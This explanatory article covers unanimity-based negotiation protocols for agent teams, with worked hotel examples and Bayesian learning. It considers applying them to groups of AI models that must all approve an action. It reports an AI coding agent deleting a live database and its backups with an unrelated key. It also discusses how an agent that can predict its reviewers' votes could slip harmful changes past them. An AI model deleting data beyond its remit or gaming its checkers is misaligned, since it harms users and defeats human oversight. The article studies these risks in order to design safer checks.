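# Unanimous agreement in teams with unpredictable preferences, and whether Bayesian models of teammates carry over to AI systems

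## Two reasons to require everyone's agreement

In multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how autonomous programs interact, a negotiation team is a group of agents that bargains as a single party. Its members share a goal but may want different things. Some teams follow a unanimity rule, under which an action goes ahead only if every member approves it. *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for such teams that dates from 2014. It lets members reach decisions they all accept, even though none of them knows beforehand what the others want. Members can also learn about each other as they negotiate by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Engineers have since begun to require that several AI models all approve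 an action before it runs. Whether the older method helps these engineers depends a good deal on why they want everyone's agreement.

### Four travellers and a hotel

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues illustrate the method with four travellers who want to stay at the same hotel on holiday. Each traveller has a software agent that bargains for them. Each agent is a team member, meaning that the joint decision needs its approval. An AI model that represents nobody can also be a team member. A mediator, a component that all the members trust, collects their proposals and votes, applies the rules and communicates with the hotel.

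The two sides have seven issues, or points of decision, to settle. To compare whole packages, each member uses a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome from 0 to 1 by how much the member wants it. In this method it is a weighted sum:

U(X) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

X is a complete offer, and xⱼ is the option it contains for issue j. Vⱼ scores that option between 0 and 1, and the weight wⱼ is how much the member cares about the issue. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The issues and options in the following table come from the paper, but the offer and Ana, the traveller who scores it, are made up.

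| Issue | Options | Offer | Ana's weight | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per traveller per night | $200 to $400 | $250 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Cancellation fee | 0% to 50% of the price | 10% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Meals | none; breakfast; breakfast and lunch; breakfast and dinner; lunch and dinner; all | breakfast and dinner | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Rooms | four individual; two twin; one triple and one individual; one apartment | two twin | 0.20 | 0.50 |
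| Payment | cash; credit card; bank transfer; deferred 3 months; deferred 6 months | credit card | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Balcony view | inner garden; main street; pool; sea; outer garden | pool | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Free extra | gym; wi-fi; a drink a day; a spa session; pool; cable TV; a guided tour | wi-fi | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each weight by its score and adding the results gives a total of 0.665. Ana's reservation utility is the lowest total she will accept. If it is 0.6, she takes the offer. At $300 a night, the price would score only 0.5, the total would fall to 0.59, and she would prefer no deal.

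An offer is unanimously acceptable when every member's utility is at least that member's reservation utility, or U_a(X) ≥ RU_a for every member a. The average utility doesn't matter. Suppose all four travellers have a reservation utility of 0.6. An offer worth 0.62 to each of them passes, but one worth 0.9 to three of them and 0.55 to the fourth fails, even though its average is above 0.8.

The weighted sum assumes that the option chosen on one issue never changes how much a member likes the options on another, so it can't represent a traveller who cares about the view only if she has a room to herself.

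Price and cancellation fee are predictable and compatible issues because everyone knows in advance that all members rank the options the same way, cheapest first. A change on such an issue that pleases one member never hurts another, though some may care about it more. The other five issues, which allow 6 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 7 = 4,200 combinations, are unpredictable because the members' rankings are unknown beforehand and may conflict. Members can still agree on an unpredictable issue. Two travellers may both prefer Paris to Berlin, Berlin to London and London to Madrid, but the destination is still unpredictable because nobody could have known in advance that they would agree.

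Members keep their weights, scores and reservation utilities private, even from teammates, and learn about each other only through what they exchange while deciding. This part of the set-up is realistic. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that plan group trips, starts from the observation that travellers' preferences are "private, often partial, and frequently in conflict". Partial preferences are hard to fit into the weighted sum, which needs a score for every option, including those a traveller has never considered.

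### Three models and a live database

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, and the backups with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment, tried to fix it by deleting some stored data, and used a digital key from an unrelated file to do so. The hosting company's system asked for no confirmation. (The host, Railway, says it later restored the data.)

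Three AI models could review each change the agent proposes to the database, and the change would run only if all three approved. Engineers have already built similar systems. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Meta in which an agent must write each intended action to a shared log before anything happens. Voters read the entry and add their votes. A decider then applies the voting rule and writes a commit or an abort, and the action runs only after a commit. An administrator sets the rule, which can require approval from both a voter built on a language model and a voter that follows fixed rules. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes the simplest version, called "hard-veto unanimity", which accepts a proposal if every module accepts it and otherwise rejects it, with no discussion.

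A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. An agent built on one adds memory, planning and tools, such as the ability to run code. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these agents with older ones, whose beliefs, goals and plans were written out by a programmer. The newer agents get their behaviour largely from training, and nobody can easily inspect what the network contains. A reward model is a network that scores the quality of an output. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a language model.

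A reward model's score resembles a utility, but it reflects learned preferences, which come from training or are estimated from data, and the true utilities are not directly known. In experiments on the hotel case, the experimenter assigns the agents' preferences and therefore knows them.

Most of the terms from the travellers' example also apply to the database. The three models are the team members, and LogAct's decider acts as the mediator, applying the rule to the votes. The issues in a proposed change are which tables it touches, when it runs, and whether a copy of the data exists elsewhere. There is no counterpart to the hotel the travellers bargain with, only an agent whose task requires the change. A designer could give every model a weighted sum over those issues, plus a reservation utility, and the arithmetic would work, but there is a problem with what the resulting number would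 measure.

### Protecting interests and catching errors

A veto can protect a member's own interests, or it can catch mistakes about a question that all the members share. Ana's 0.59 describes her own preferences. If she would rather stay at home than pay $300 a night, nobody can show her to be wrong, and her veto stops the other three from booking without her agreement. Whether a database change destroys customers' reservations doesn't depend on the three models' scores. Each score is an estimate, so each model has a veto in case the other two models' estimates are wrong.

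Voting theorists have long known the distinction. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. On one view, votes express idiosyncratic preferences, and voting serves to find a compromise. On the other, some options really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which ones. Philosophers draw a similar line when they judge decision procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes judging a procedure epistemically, only by whether its decisions are correct by an external standard, from judging it procedurally, by whether it respects people's right to take part.

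*Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) puts both kinds of voter in a single model. A group must choose between the status quo and a reform, and nobody can directly observe whether the reform is good. Members with common values want the reform only if it is good, and each has one piece of unreliable private evidence. Members with private values prefer the status quo either way. The paper also lists the usual reasons for giving members vetoes: people might refuse to join without one, the group may need everybody's support to carry out the decision, and vetoes reduce mistaken approvals. Only the last reason concerns errors. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues argue only from members' interests. A traveller whose agent accepts a deal she finds unacceptable may lose trust in the group or stop using the service.

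The hotel method lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a member who dislikes the rooms can sensibly accept them if the price is low enough. A checker, however, needs at least one condition that nothing else can offset. If a model scores database changes by the same kind of sum, with a weight of 0.3 on the safety of the data and 0.7 on speed, cost and everything else, it can give a change 0.7 while predicting with certainty that the data will be lost. With a reservation utility of 0.6, it would approve that change.

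Similar members help a team of travellers, because people with the same tastes agree quickly and each person's veto still protects them. Three copies of one model will also agree quickly, but they are prone to shared errors, which are mistakes that several models make on the same case more often than expected by chance.

Abstention, in which a group takes no action because it found no agreement, also means different things in the two groups. If the travellers go home without a booking, perhaps no offer would have suited all four, in which case the rule worked as intended. If the models block a harmless change, at least one of them has made a mistake. That mistake is probably less harmful than a false approval, in which the group approves an action it should have rejected, but if the models blocked every change, the database would be of little use.

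Whether a group includes AI models does not determine which kind of veto it has. In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) gives language-model agents personas with preferences and personal goals, and has them plan a trip together. One agent proposes an itinerary and the others vote on it under one of five rules: unanimity, a majority, a single decider, or either of two rules that compare the members' scores. Under unanimity, these agents have the same kind of veto as real travellers, although their personas are fictional.

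In some groups, both reasons apply. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) study agents that each act for a different user but share a codebase, calendar, budget or booking. In their lodging task, the travellers' payments must add up to the listed price, so if one traveller pays less, others must pay more. In a software task, four users each want a faulty piece of code repaired and merged before a release freeze, but the machines that test the code cannot get through all four repairs in time. If that group had a unanimity rule, an agent might refuse a colleague's repair because it breaks the software, or because it would push its own user's repair past the deadline. The vote would look the same in both cases, so a designer who wants to know the agent's reason has to ask for more than a yes or a no.

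### What a member can learn from a vote

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose Ana and Ben are a team of two, and Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to prefer an apartment or individual rooms. She expects him to vote for an apartment offer with probability 0.8 if he prefers apartments, and 0.3 if he prefers individual rooms, since the rest of the package might win him over. If Ben votes yes, the probability that he prefers apartments rises to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. Team members in the hotel method use Bayes' rule similarly, to estimate which combinations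 of unpredictable issues their teammates and the hotel are likely to accept.

The numbers Ana used to learn about Ben can also be used to learn about a database change. If the change has an even chance of being safe, and a model that approves 80% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones approves it, the operators get the same result as Ana, a probability of 0.73 that the change is safe. Conitzer and Sandholm use the rule as the operators do, with the correct outcome as the hypothesis and the votes as the evidence. The calculation can be repeated with the same percentages for a second and a third approval only if the models' errors are independent of one another, given whether the change is safe.

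### What would have to carry over

Requiring unanimity protects every member in the hotel case because each can calculate its own utility exactly and never approves an offer below its reservation utility. A language model's approval isn't based on such a formula. If a designer used the hotel method for a group of AI models, all three models could vote yes on an action that one of them, or the user it represents, would have refused if the same question had been phrased differently.

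Travellers who learn about their teammates can better guess what the others will accept, which should save them some hopeless proposals. The same knowledge could do damage among checkers, because an agent that can predict which changes the three models will approve can also more easily get a bad change past them.

The booking requires only four honest approvals, so the travellers hardly need to ask what a unanimous vote shows. The database's operators do need to ask whether it shows that an action is safe. Balakrishnan and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee that a voter built on a language model will always catch an unsafe action. If each of three voters misses some, the operators need to know how often all three miss the same one.

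## Running a team decision in which every member has a veto

The travellers can trust a unanimous approval because of the procedure behind it. In the 2014 protocol, members first tell the mediator which combinations of rooms, meals and so on they could never accept. The team and the hotel then take turns making offers until one side accepts or time runs out. To build an offer, the team votes on the unpredictable issues, then uses the predictable ones, such as price, to give each member what they still lack.

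Suppose two travellers, Carmen and David, negotiate a smaller booking with the hotel, covering price, rooms and meals. Price is the only predictable issue, and its score falls steadily from 1 at $200 to 0 at $400. Both travellers have a reservation utility of 0.5.

| | Carmen | David |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on price | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Weight on rooms | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weight on meals | 0.20 | 0.25 |
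| Score for two individual rooms | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score for a twin room | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score for an apartment | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score for no meals | 0 | 0 |
| Score for breakfast | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Score for breakfast and dinner | 1.0 | 0.4 |

### Striking out hopeless combinations

Before the bargaining starts, each member works out its forbidden set, the combinations of unpredictable issues that it could never accept, whatever else the hotel offered:

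F_a = {X′ : U_a(X′) + maxPR_a < RU_a}

X′ is a partial offer that fixes every unpredictable issue and leaves the predictable ones open. U_a(X′) is the utility member a gets from the fixed issues. The predictable issues could add at most maxPR_a, the sum of a's weights on them.

An apartment with breakfast gives Carmen 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The lowest possible price adds 0.40, for a total of 0.46, which is still below 0.5, so she puts the combination on her list.

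Members send their lists to the mediator privately. The mediator merges them and shares the merged list with the team. After that, nobody can propose a combination that even one member has listed. The next table gives the highest total each traveller could reach with each combination, at $200 a night.

| Rooms | Meals | Carmen's best total | David's best total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | None | 0.80 | 0.30 | Forbidden by David |
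| Individual | Breakfast | 0.86 | 0.55 | Open |
| Individual | Breakfast and dinner | 1.00 | 0.40 | Forbidden by David |
| Twin | None | 0.60 | 0.55 | Open |
| Twin | Breakfast | 0.66 | 0.80 | Open |
| Twin | Breakfast and dinner | 0.80 | 0.65 | Open |
| Apartment | None | 0.40 | 0.75 | Forbidden by Carmen |
| Apartment | Breakfast | 0.46 | 1.00 | Forbidden by Carmen |
| Apartment | Breakfast and dinner | 0.60 | 0.85 | Open |

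Each traveller has ruled out the other's favourite. The five remaining combinations can still be unacceptable, depending on the price. For instance, Carmen would accept a twin room without meals only at $250 or less.

If the merged list leaves few combinations, the mediator can advise the team not to negotiate at all, or to look for other partners. This can easily happen. In simulated teams with dissimilar tastes, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues found that members struck out 35% of the combinations when their reservation utilities were 0.35, and 91% when they were 0.65. The list also reveals some private information. In a team of two, Carmen can remove her own entries to see David's.

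### Building the team's offer

Members don't start by asking for the least they would accept. Each has a current demand, which falls as the deadline approaches:

s_a(t) = 1 − (1 − RU_a) × (t/T)^(1/β_a)

Here t is the time that has passed and T is the deadline. The demand starts at 1, the utility of the best imaginable outcome, and falls to the member's reservation utility at the deadline. If β_a is 1, the demand falls at a constant rate. If β_a is below 1, the member concedes mostly near the deadline, and if it is above 1, mostly early on. For example, if Carmen and David each have a reservation utility of 0.5, a deadline of ten rounds and a β of 1, each demands 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 in round 8.

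To start an offer, every member privately proposes one open combination that could still let it reach its current demand. A basic member picks at random among those that qualify, while a Bayesian member tries to predict which of them its teammates and the hotel would accept. In round 8, all five open combinations qualify for Carmen and three for David. Suppose Carmen picks a twin room without meals, and David picks a twin room with breakfast and dinner.

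The mediator publishes the proposals without names, and the members vote by Borda count. Each member ranks the proposals, and a proposal earns one point for every proposal ranked below it. The proposal with the most points wins. Of the two proposals here, Carmen gets 0.40 from David's and only 0.20 from her own, so she ranks his first. David also ranks his own first, so it wins by two points to none.

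Now the mediator asks what price each of them needs. Both get 0.40 from the room and meals and want 0.60, so each needs another 0.20 from the price. Carmen, who gives price a weight of 0.40, needs a price score of 0.5, or $300. David's weight is only 0.25, so he needs a score of 0.8, or $240. The mediator chooses $240 because it is best for the team. This gives David exactly 0.60 and Carmen 0.72, and the mediator sends the offer to the hotel.

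With several predictable issues, the mediator fills them in one at a time. It starts with the issue on which the hotel has conceded most, because it assumes the hotel cares least about that one. Members drop out once they have what they demand, and when nobody is left, the mediator sets the remaining issues to suit the hotel. If the cancellation fee were also open in this example and the mediator had started with price, it would offer the hotel the full 50% fee, since both travellers would have been satisfied before it set the fee.

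Anyone who implements the protocol will have to decide what happens when no one can make a proposal and how to break ties. Neither traveller can propose anything before round 3, because their demands are still above the best total that any open combination allows. Ties are likely in a small team. If Carmen had proposed individual rooms with breakfast, each traveller would have ranked their own proposal first, for one point each. If Carmen had then won the tie-break, David would have reached only 0.55, even after asking for $200. The mediator would still have sent that offer, which is below David's demand of 0.60 but acceptable to him.

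### Voting on the hotel's reply

Suppose the hotel turns down $240 and offers the same room and meals at $270. The mediator checks the offer against the merged list. If the combination were forbidden, the mediator would reject it automatically but still show the offer to the members, who might learn something from it. This combination isn't forbidden, so the members vote anonymously, and the team accepts only if all of them vote yes.

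A member votes yes if the offer is worth at least as much as that member currently demands. At $270, the offer is worth 0.66 to Carmen and 0.5625 to David. David would have voted no in round 8, but his demand falls to 0.55 in round 9, so both vote yes and they have a booking.

A yes in this protocol therefore means that the offer is at or above the member's reservation utility. A no is harder to interpret, because the member may find the offer acceptable but be holding out for a better one.

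### Why every agreement is acceptable to everyone

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues prove the guarantee by contradiction. Suppose the team reaches an agreement X that is worth less than RU_a to some member a. Then either the team accepted the hotel's offer or the hotel accepted the team's.

If the team accepted the hotel's offer X, then member a voted for it. Members vote yes only when an offer meets their current demand, which never falls below their reservation utility. So X is worth at least RU_a to member a, which contradicts the assumption.

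If the hotel accepted the team's offer, the combination X′ in that offer was not on the merged list, so it was not on a's own list either. By the definition of the forbidden set, U_a(X′) + maxPR_a ≥ RU_a. The mediator then filled in the predictable issues. If a reached its demand, it had at least RU_a, and later issues could only add to that. If a never reached its demand, it asked for the best value on every predictable issue. The mediator always takes the best value that anyone asks for, so a received all of maxPR_a. In both cases a's total is at least RU_a, which is a contradiction.

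The first half of the proof assumes that members know their own utilities and reservation utilities and vote accordingly, and that they can trust the mediator to count the votes. The second half also assumes that members draw up their lists and answer the questions about price according to the same utilities, that the mediator merges the lists correctly, and that it knows which issues are predictable. Without that knowledge, the mediator can't tell which of the requested values is best for everyone.

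Suppose the hotel's location were also negotiable, and the mediator assumed that all guests want to be as close to the city centre as possible. A light sleeper asks to be three kilometres from the centre, a teammate asks for half a kilometre, and the mediator picks half a kilometre. The offer's total utility for the light sleeper may now be below her reservation utility, but she would have no chance to vote against it, because the team's own offers go to the hotel without a final vote.

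A designer could close this gap by asking every member to confirm that the finished offer gives it at least its reservation utility. The first half of the proof would then cover both cases. The forbidden lists, the Borda count and the questions about price would only help the team find offers that pass this check, and the guarantee would depend entirely on members being able to recognise and refuse an unacceptable offer.

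The proof doesn't use Bayesian learning. A member's predictions affect only which open combination it proposes, and the proof works for any open combination, including one picked at random. The guarantee is therefore the same however accurate the predictions are.

### A veto does not produce a deal

The proof covers only the agreements the team reaches. The team may reach none if members strike out every combination or the hotel refuses every offer until the deadline.

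*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) distinguishes the power to refuse an offer from the ability to find a good one. In the experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Over 60 games with two offers each, 83 of the 120 offers would have left one group worse off than the fallback, and that group's representative vetoed every one. The other 37 offers helped every group, and all passed.

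In every game, the representative who stood to lose had asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but the proposer often put forward something else. In one game, the fallback gave the groups 41, 42 and 42 points, and the second representative asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60. The first representative instead offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71, the second vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. Ali found that when proposers could see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number of games that ended in a deal good for everyone rose from 6 of 60 to 31 of 60.

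The 2014 protocol would probably have led to a better result in that game. With the fallback payoffs as reservation utilities, the second representative would have struck out the 77–33–71 plan in advance. If each representative had then proposed its favourite remaining plan, the first would have named one that paid 57, 47 and 50, and the other two would have named the 51–58–60 plan, which would have won the Borda count by two points to one. The protocol stops any single member from controlling the ballot, which matters a good deal when proposers are greedy or miss the better plan.

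### Members that exaggerate

Members can also lose deals by overstating what they need. Suppose Carmen claims that she could never accept anything except individual rooms with breakfast. David's honest list of what he could never accept doesn't include that combination, so it is the only one left. He can accept it at $240 or less. If the hotel agrees to $240, Carmen gets 0.78, up from the 0.66 she got by being honest, and David gets exactly 0.5.

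As Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues point out, the agreement is still acceptable to both travellers, because David's own list and demands protect him whatever Carmen claims. But if the hotel won't rent two individual rooms at that price, they get no deal. With honest lists, both would have accepted the twin room with breakfast and dinner at any price up to $320. Similarly, if Carmen insists on $200 when she would accept $300, the hotel is more likely to refuse the team's offer.

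Understating is more dangerous for the member who does it. If Carmen omitted the apartment with breakfast from her list, the team could propose it to the hotel, and the hotel could accept before she could vote.

### The simpler model from 2012

The protocol grew out of an earlier one by some of the same researchers. In *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams*, Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues (2012) assumed that team members all want the same direction on every issue, as they do on price. Their mediator sets every issue, one at a time. Where members want more of something, such as quality, it takes the highest value anyone requests, and where they want less, it takes the lowest. Members can give up their say on issues that matter little to them, and the mediator sets any issue that no member cares about in the other side's favour.

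This model needs no forbidden lists or Borda count, since a member can always reach its demand by asking for enough. It also gives a stronger guarantee, because every offer the team sends meets every member's current demand, whereas David could end up with 0.55 when he was demanding 0.60. The method does not work for rooms, because the team cannot choose an apartment by taking a maximum or minimum. *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016) gives this as the reason the older model can't handle unpredictable issues, and leaves the problem to future work. The 2014 protocol keeps the older procedure for predictable issues and adds the forbidden lists and Borda count for unpredictable ones.

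In the 2012 paper, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues also asked what happens if outsiders plant agents in the team. Suppose three of the five members of a buying team are agents planted by a seller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two real buyers ask for prices of 0.1 and 0.2, and the planted agents ask for 0.9, 0.85 and 1. The mediator takes the lowest, 0.1, so the seller gains nothing. The planted agents also can't make the team accept a bad offer from the seller, because either real buyer can veto it.

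A rival buyer who wants the deal to fail can easily block it by planting one agent in the team to vote no every time or ask for prices that no seller would accept. When every simulated team contained such an agent, the members' average utility fell from 0.71 to 0.24 in long negotiations. The researchers advise against using the model unless members are "extremely sure that no competitor agent has infiltrated the team".

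The 2014 protocol has the same weakness and protects members less well against the seller. Three planted agents in a team of five can outvote the real buyers in the Borda count. They can also add to their forbidden lists until only the seller's favourite combinations remain. The real buyers would still get their reservation utilities, but perhaps nothing more.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues tested exaggeration in the 2012 model as well. When all four members of a team exaggerated heavily, failures rose from 206 to 324 in 4,800 simulated negotiations, and average utility fell from about 0.71 to 0.69. They conclude that members have little reason to exaggerate. That conclusion may not hold for the 2014 protocol, where Carmen gains at David's expense when she pads her list. In the 2012 model, teammates share a greedy member's gains because a lower price benefits the whole team.

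### What an AI group can meet by design

The mediator is the easiest part to get right. Engineers can use ordinary code, like the decider in LogAct, to merge lists, add up points and refuse to act without every vote, and they can test that code thoroughly. They could not test the mediator as thoroughly if a language model collected and interpreted the votes.

Code can also make members vote in line with their utilities by calculating each agent's vote from its utility function and reservation utility, if both are in a form that a program can read. If the model casts the vote itself, its consistency needs to be measured. Ali's voters made no mistakes on the 120 offers, but they saw their own payoff next to the fallback each time, so they only had to compare two numbers. Ali had also screened the model beforehand, requiring at least 23 correct decisions out of 24, and had excluded a smaller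 model that got 22.

Designers can make an issue predictable by writing the same order of preference into every agent. For the three models that review database changes, they might specify that a recent backup is always better than an old one. Reviewers can disagree even on issues that look predictable. One concerned with data loss wants a change to delete as few records as possible, while one concerned with privacy law wants every expired record deleted. If the agents already have their own preferences, someone has to find out whether they agree. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) notes that a team can find this out only if its members are willing to share information.

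The remaining assumption is that members know their own utilities. This is guaranteed by design only when their preferences are assigned. If their preferences are learned, an error in a member's utility function affects both its forbidden list and its vote, so neither can be used to correct the other.

A designer who has assigned every utility function may not need the protocol, because a program that can read all the functions can search directly for outcomes that every member accepts. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* gives two reasons against letting a mediator combine everyone's full preferences: users want privacy, and members may exaggerate to get their way. These reasons apply to agents that act for different people, such as the four travellers or the users who share a codebase, but not to three reviewers that one company has set up to protect one database.

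The reviewers could still use the forbidden list to keep speed and cost from making up for lost data. With a reservation utility of 0.6, a weight on safety above 0.4 rules out every change that scores 0 on safety, because the other criteria add up to less than 0.6. But at a weight of 0.41, a change that scores only 0.03 on safety can still pass. It is more reliable for each reviewer to list every change that deletes data without a backup, whatever its weighted sum. The mediator excludes anything a member lists, so the group loses some harmless changes but the guarantee still holds.

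## Learning what teammates will accept

The merged forbidden list removes combinations that could never win unanimous agreement, but members may still have thousands to choose from. When Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues simulated teams of four with moderately different tastes and reservation utilities of 0.5, the members struck out about a third of the hotel's 4,200 combinations, leaving almost 2,800. Bayesian members differ from basic ones only in how they choose which of the remaining combinations to propose.

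### Counting options in past offers

A Bayesian member keeps two classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Here the categories are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", with one classifier for the team as a whole and the other for the hotel. Neither needs data from earlier negotiations, because the member collects examples during the current one.

| Classifier | Examples of acceptable combinations | Examples of unacceptable combinations |
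|---|---|---|
| Team | Winners of the Borda count | The merged forbidden list; combinations in hotel offers that the team rejected |
| Hotel | Combinations in the hotel's own offers | Combinations in team offers that the hotel rejected |

To judge a new combination X′, the member looks at each option in it separately and counts how often that option appears among the acceptable and unacceptable examples. It then applies Bayes' rule:

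P(acc | X′) = P(acc) × ∏ P(xⱼ | acc) / [P(acc) × ∏ P(xⱼ | acc) + P(not acc) × ∏ P(xⱼ | not acc)]

P(acc) is the probability, before looking at the options, that a combination is acceptable. P(xⱼ | acc) is the share of acceptable examples that contain option xⱼ, and ∏ means multiplying these shares across all the unpredictable issues.

Suppose Ana's agent is considering twin rooms with breakfast. It has 10 acceptable and 100 unacceptable examples for the team, and its prior is 0.5. Twin rooms appear in 6 of the acceptable examples and 20 of the unacceptable ones, and breakfast appears in 5 and 25 respectively. To keep the calculation short, suppose the payment method, view and free extra are equally common in both groups, so they cancel out. The score for acceptable is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the score for unacceptable is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025. The probability that the team will accept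 the combination is 0.15 / 0.175, or about 0.86.

The result depends heavily on the prior, which Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues leave open. If Ana's agent based it on the share of acceptable examples, 10 out of 110, the same counts would give only 0.375. Changing the prior doesn't change the order in which one classifier ranks the combinations, but it can change the member's final choice, because the member adds the two classifiers' results together:

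score(X′) = w_team × P_team(acc | X′) + w_hotel × P_hotel(acc | X′)

The two weights add up to 1. If the hotel has only a 0.30 probability of accepting twin rooms with breakfast, that offer scores 0.58 with equal weights. An apartment with breakfast and dinner, with an acceptance probability of 0.60 for the team and 0.70 for the hotel, scores 0.65, so Ana's agent proposes the apartment. With a weight of 0.75 on the team, the twin rooms would score 0.72 and the apartment 0.625, so the agent would propose the twin rooms.

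Counting is cheap, so a member can update both classifiers after every offer, and a group could bargain with several hotels at once.

### Proposing at random first

Early in a negotiation, a member has too few examples to make useful predictions. In experiments by Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues, Bayesian members therefore made random proposals for the first 126 seconds (70%) of a three-minute negotiation while they collected examples. After that, they still proposed at random with a probability of 30%, so that a few misleading examples would not keep them stuck on a mediocre combination.

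The paper's text and formula appear to define the escape probability in opposite ways. In the text, it is the probability that a member ignores its classifiers and picks at random. In the formula, the member draws a random number and uses its classifiers only if the number is no higher than the escape probability. With a setting of 30%, members would use their classifiers for 70% of late proposals under the text's definition, but for only 30% under the formula's. If proposals are spread evenly over the three minutes, that is 21% or 9% of all proposals. It is unclear which version produced the published results, so anyone who rebuilds the method should try both.

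### What learning added

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues ran their tests on the hotel case, with all seven issues and a reservation utility of 0.5 for each of the four members. They measured how similar two members were by the average gap between their utilities across all possible offers, then formed teams whose members had high, average or low similarity. Each team negotiated with each version of the hotel 20 times.

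The hotel followed one of four strategies. Agent K, an entrant in a 2010 negotiation competition, concedes little. Nice Tit-for-Tat concedes when the other side does. Boulware holds out until the deadline is close, and Conceder concedes early.

The next table shows the team's average joint utility, which is the product of the four members' utilities. The first number in each cell is for four basic members and the second is for four Bayesian ones.

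| Hotel's strategy | Similar team | Average team | Dissimilar team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent K | 0.259 → 0.263 | 0.211 → 0.248 | 0.174 → 0.209 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.173 → 0.164 | 0.141 → 0.158 | 0.184 → 0.196 |
| Boulware | 0.223 → 0.224 | 0.210 → 0.224 | 0.254 → 0.271 |
| Conceder | 0.561 → 0.557 | 0.386 → 0.390 | 0.472 → 0.475 |

Learning made no significant difference to similar teams, because a member with typical tastes already proposes what its teammates like. Average and dissimilar teams gained from learning, mostly against Agent K, and their joint utility tended to rise with the number of Bayesian members.

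The gains look larger than they are because joint utility is the product of the members' utilities. Four members with a utility of 0.68 each have a joint utility of about 0.21, and four with 0.71 each have about 0.25. The 18% improvement for average teams against Agent K is equivalent to each member gaining about 4%. Individual members may have gained more or less than that, because joint utility also rises when the members' shares become more equal or when fewer negotiations fail. Fewer failures probably explain part of the result for dissimilar teams, because Agent K's average utility also rose, from 0.397 to 0.457.

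The Conceder negotiations ended after 62 to 88 seconds on average, and none lasted the 126 seconds needed for learning to start. The Bayesian members were still proposing at random, like the basic ones, so the differences of 0.003 or 0.004 in the bottom row are due to chance.

The protocol often made more difference than the learning. The researchers also tested an older method in which members vote unanimously on the hotel's offers but choose their own offers by Borda count, without forbidden lists. Dissimilar teams facing Agent K had a joint utility of 0.07 with the older method. With the new protocol, they had 0.174 with basic members and 0.209 with Bayesian members. The older method also chooses proposals differently, so the forbidden lists may not account for all of the increase from 0.07 to 0.174.

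Learning helped more clearly when the hotel was a team too. Agents for four travellers bargained with agents for four hotel managers, and both sides used the 2014 protocol. Without any Bayesian members, 80 of the 160 negotiations failed. When two or all four members of one team were Bayesian, both teams' joint utilities rose, and they were higher still when both teams had Bayesian members. A team can benefit from Bayesian members on the other side because they look for combinations that both sides will accept.

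### Hotels that reveal little

The hotel classifier worked poorly against two of the four strategies. Near the end of a negotiation, a hotel using Nice Tit-for-Tat had offered an average of only five different combinations out of 4,200. A hotel using Boulware asked for its favourite options until late in the negotiation, so the classifier had almost no evidence about which others it would accept. Against both strategies, Bayesian teams raised their own joint utility without finding better deals for the hotel, and the Nice Tit-for-Tat hotel did slightly worse against them than against basic teams.

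Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues also varied the weights on the two classifiers. When the team and Agent K cared equally about the unpredictable issues, equal weights led to a deal in 84.2% of negotiations. A weight of 0.75 on the hotel raised this to 91.1% but lowered the team's joint utility from 0.168 to 0.155. A weight of 0.75 on the team lowered both the deal rate, to 58.7%, and the joint utility, to 0.116. Members who focus on pleasing each other can easily make offers that a tough opponent refuses. Against Nice Tit-for-Tat and Boulware, favouring the team usually worked best, because both hotels gave in near the deadline.

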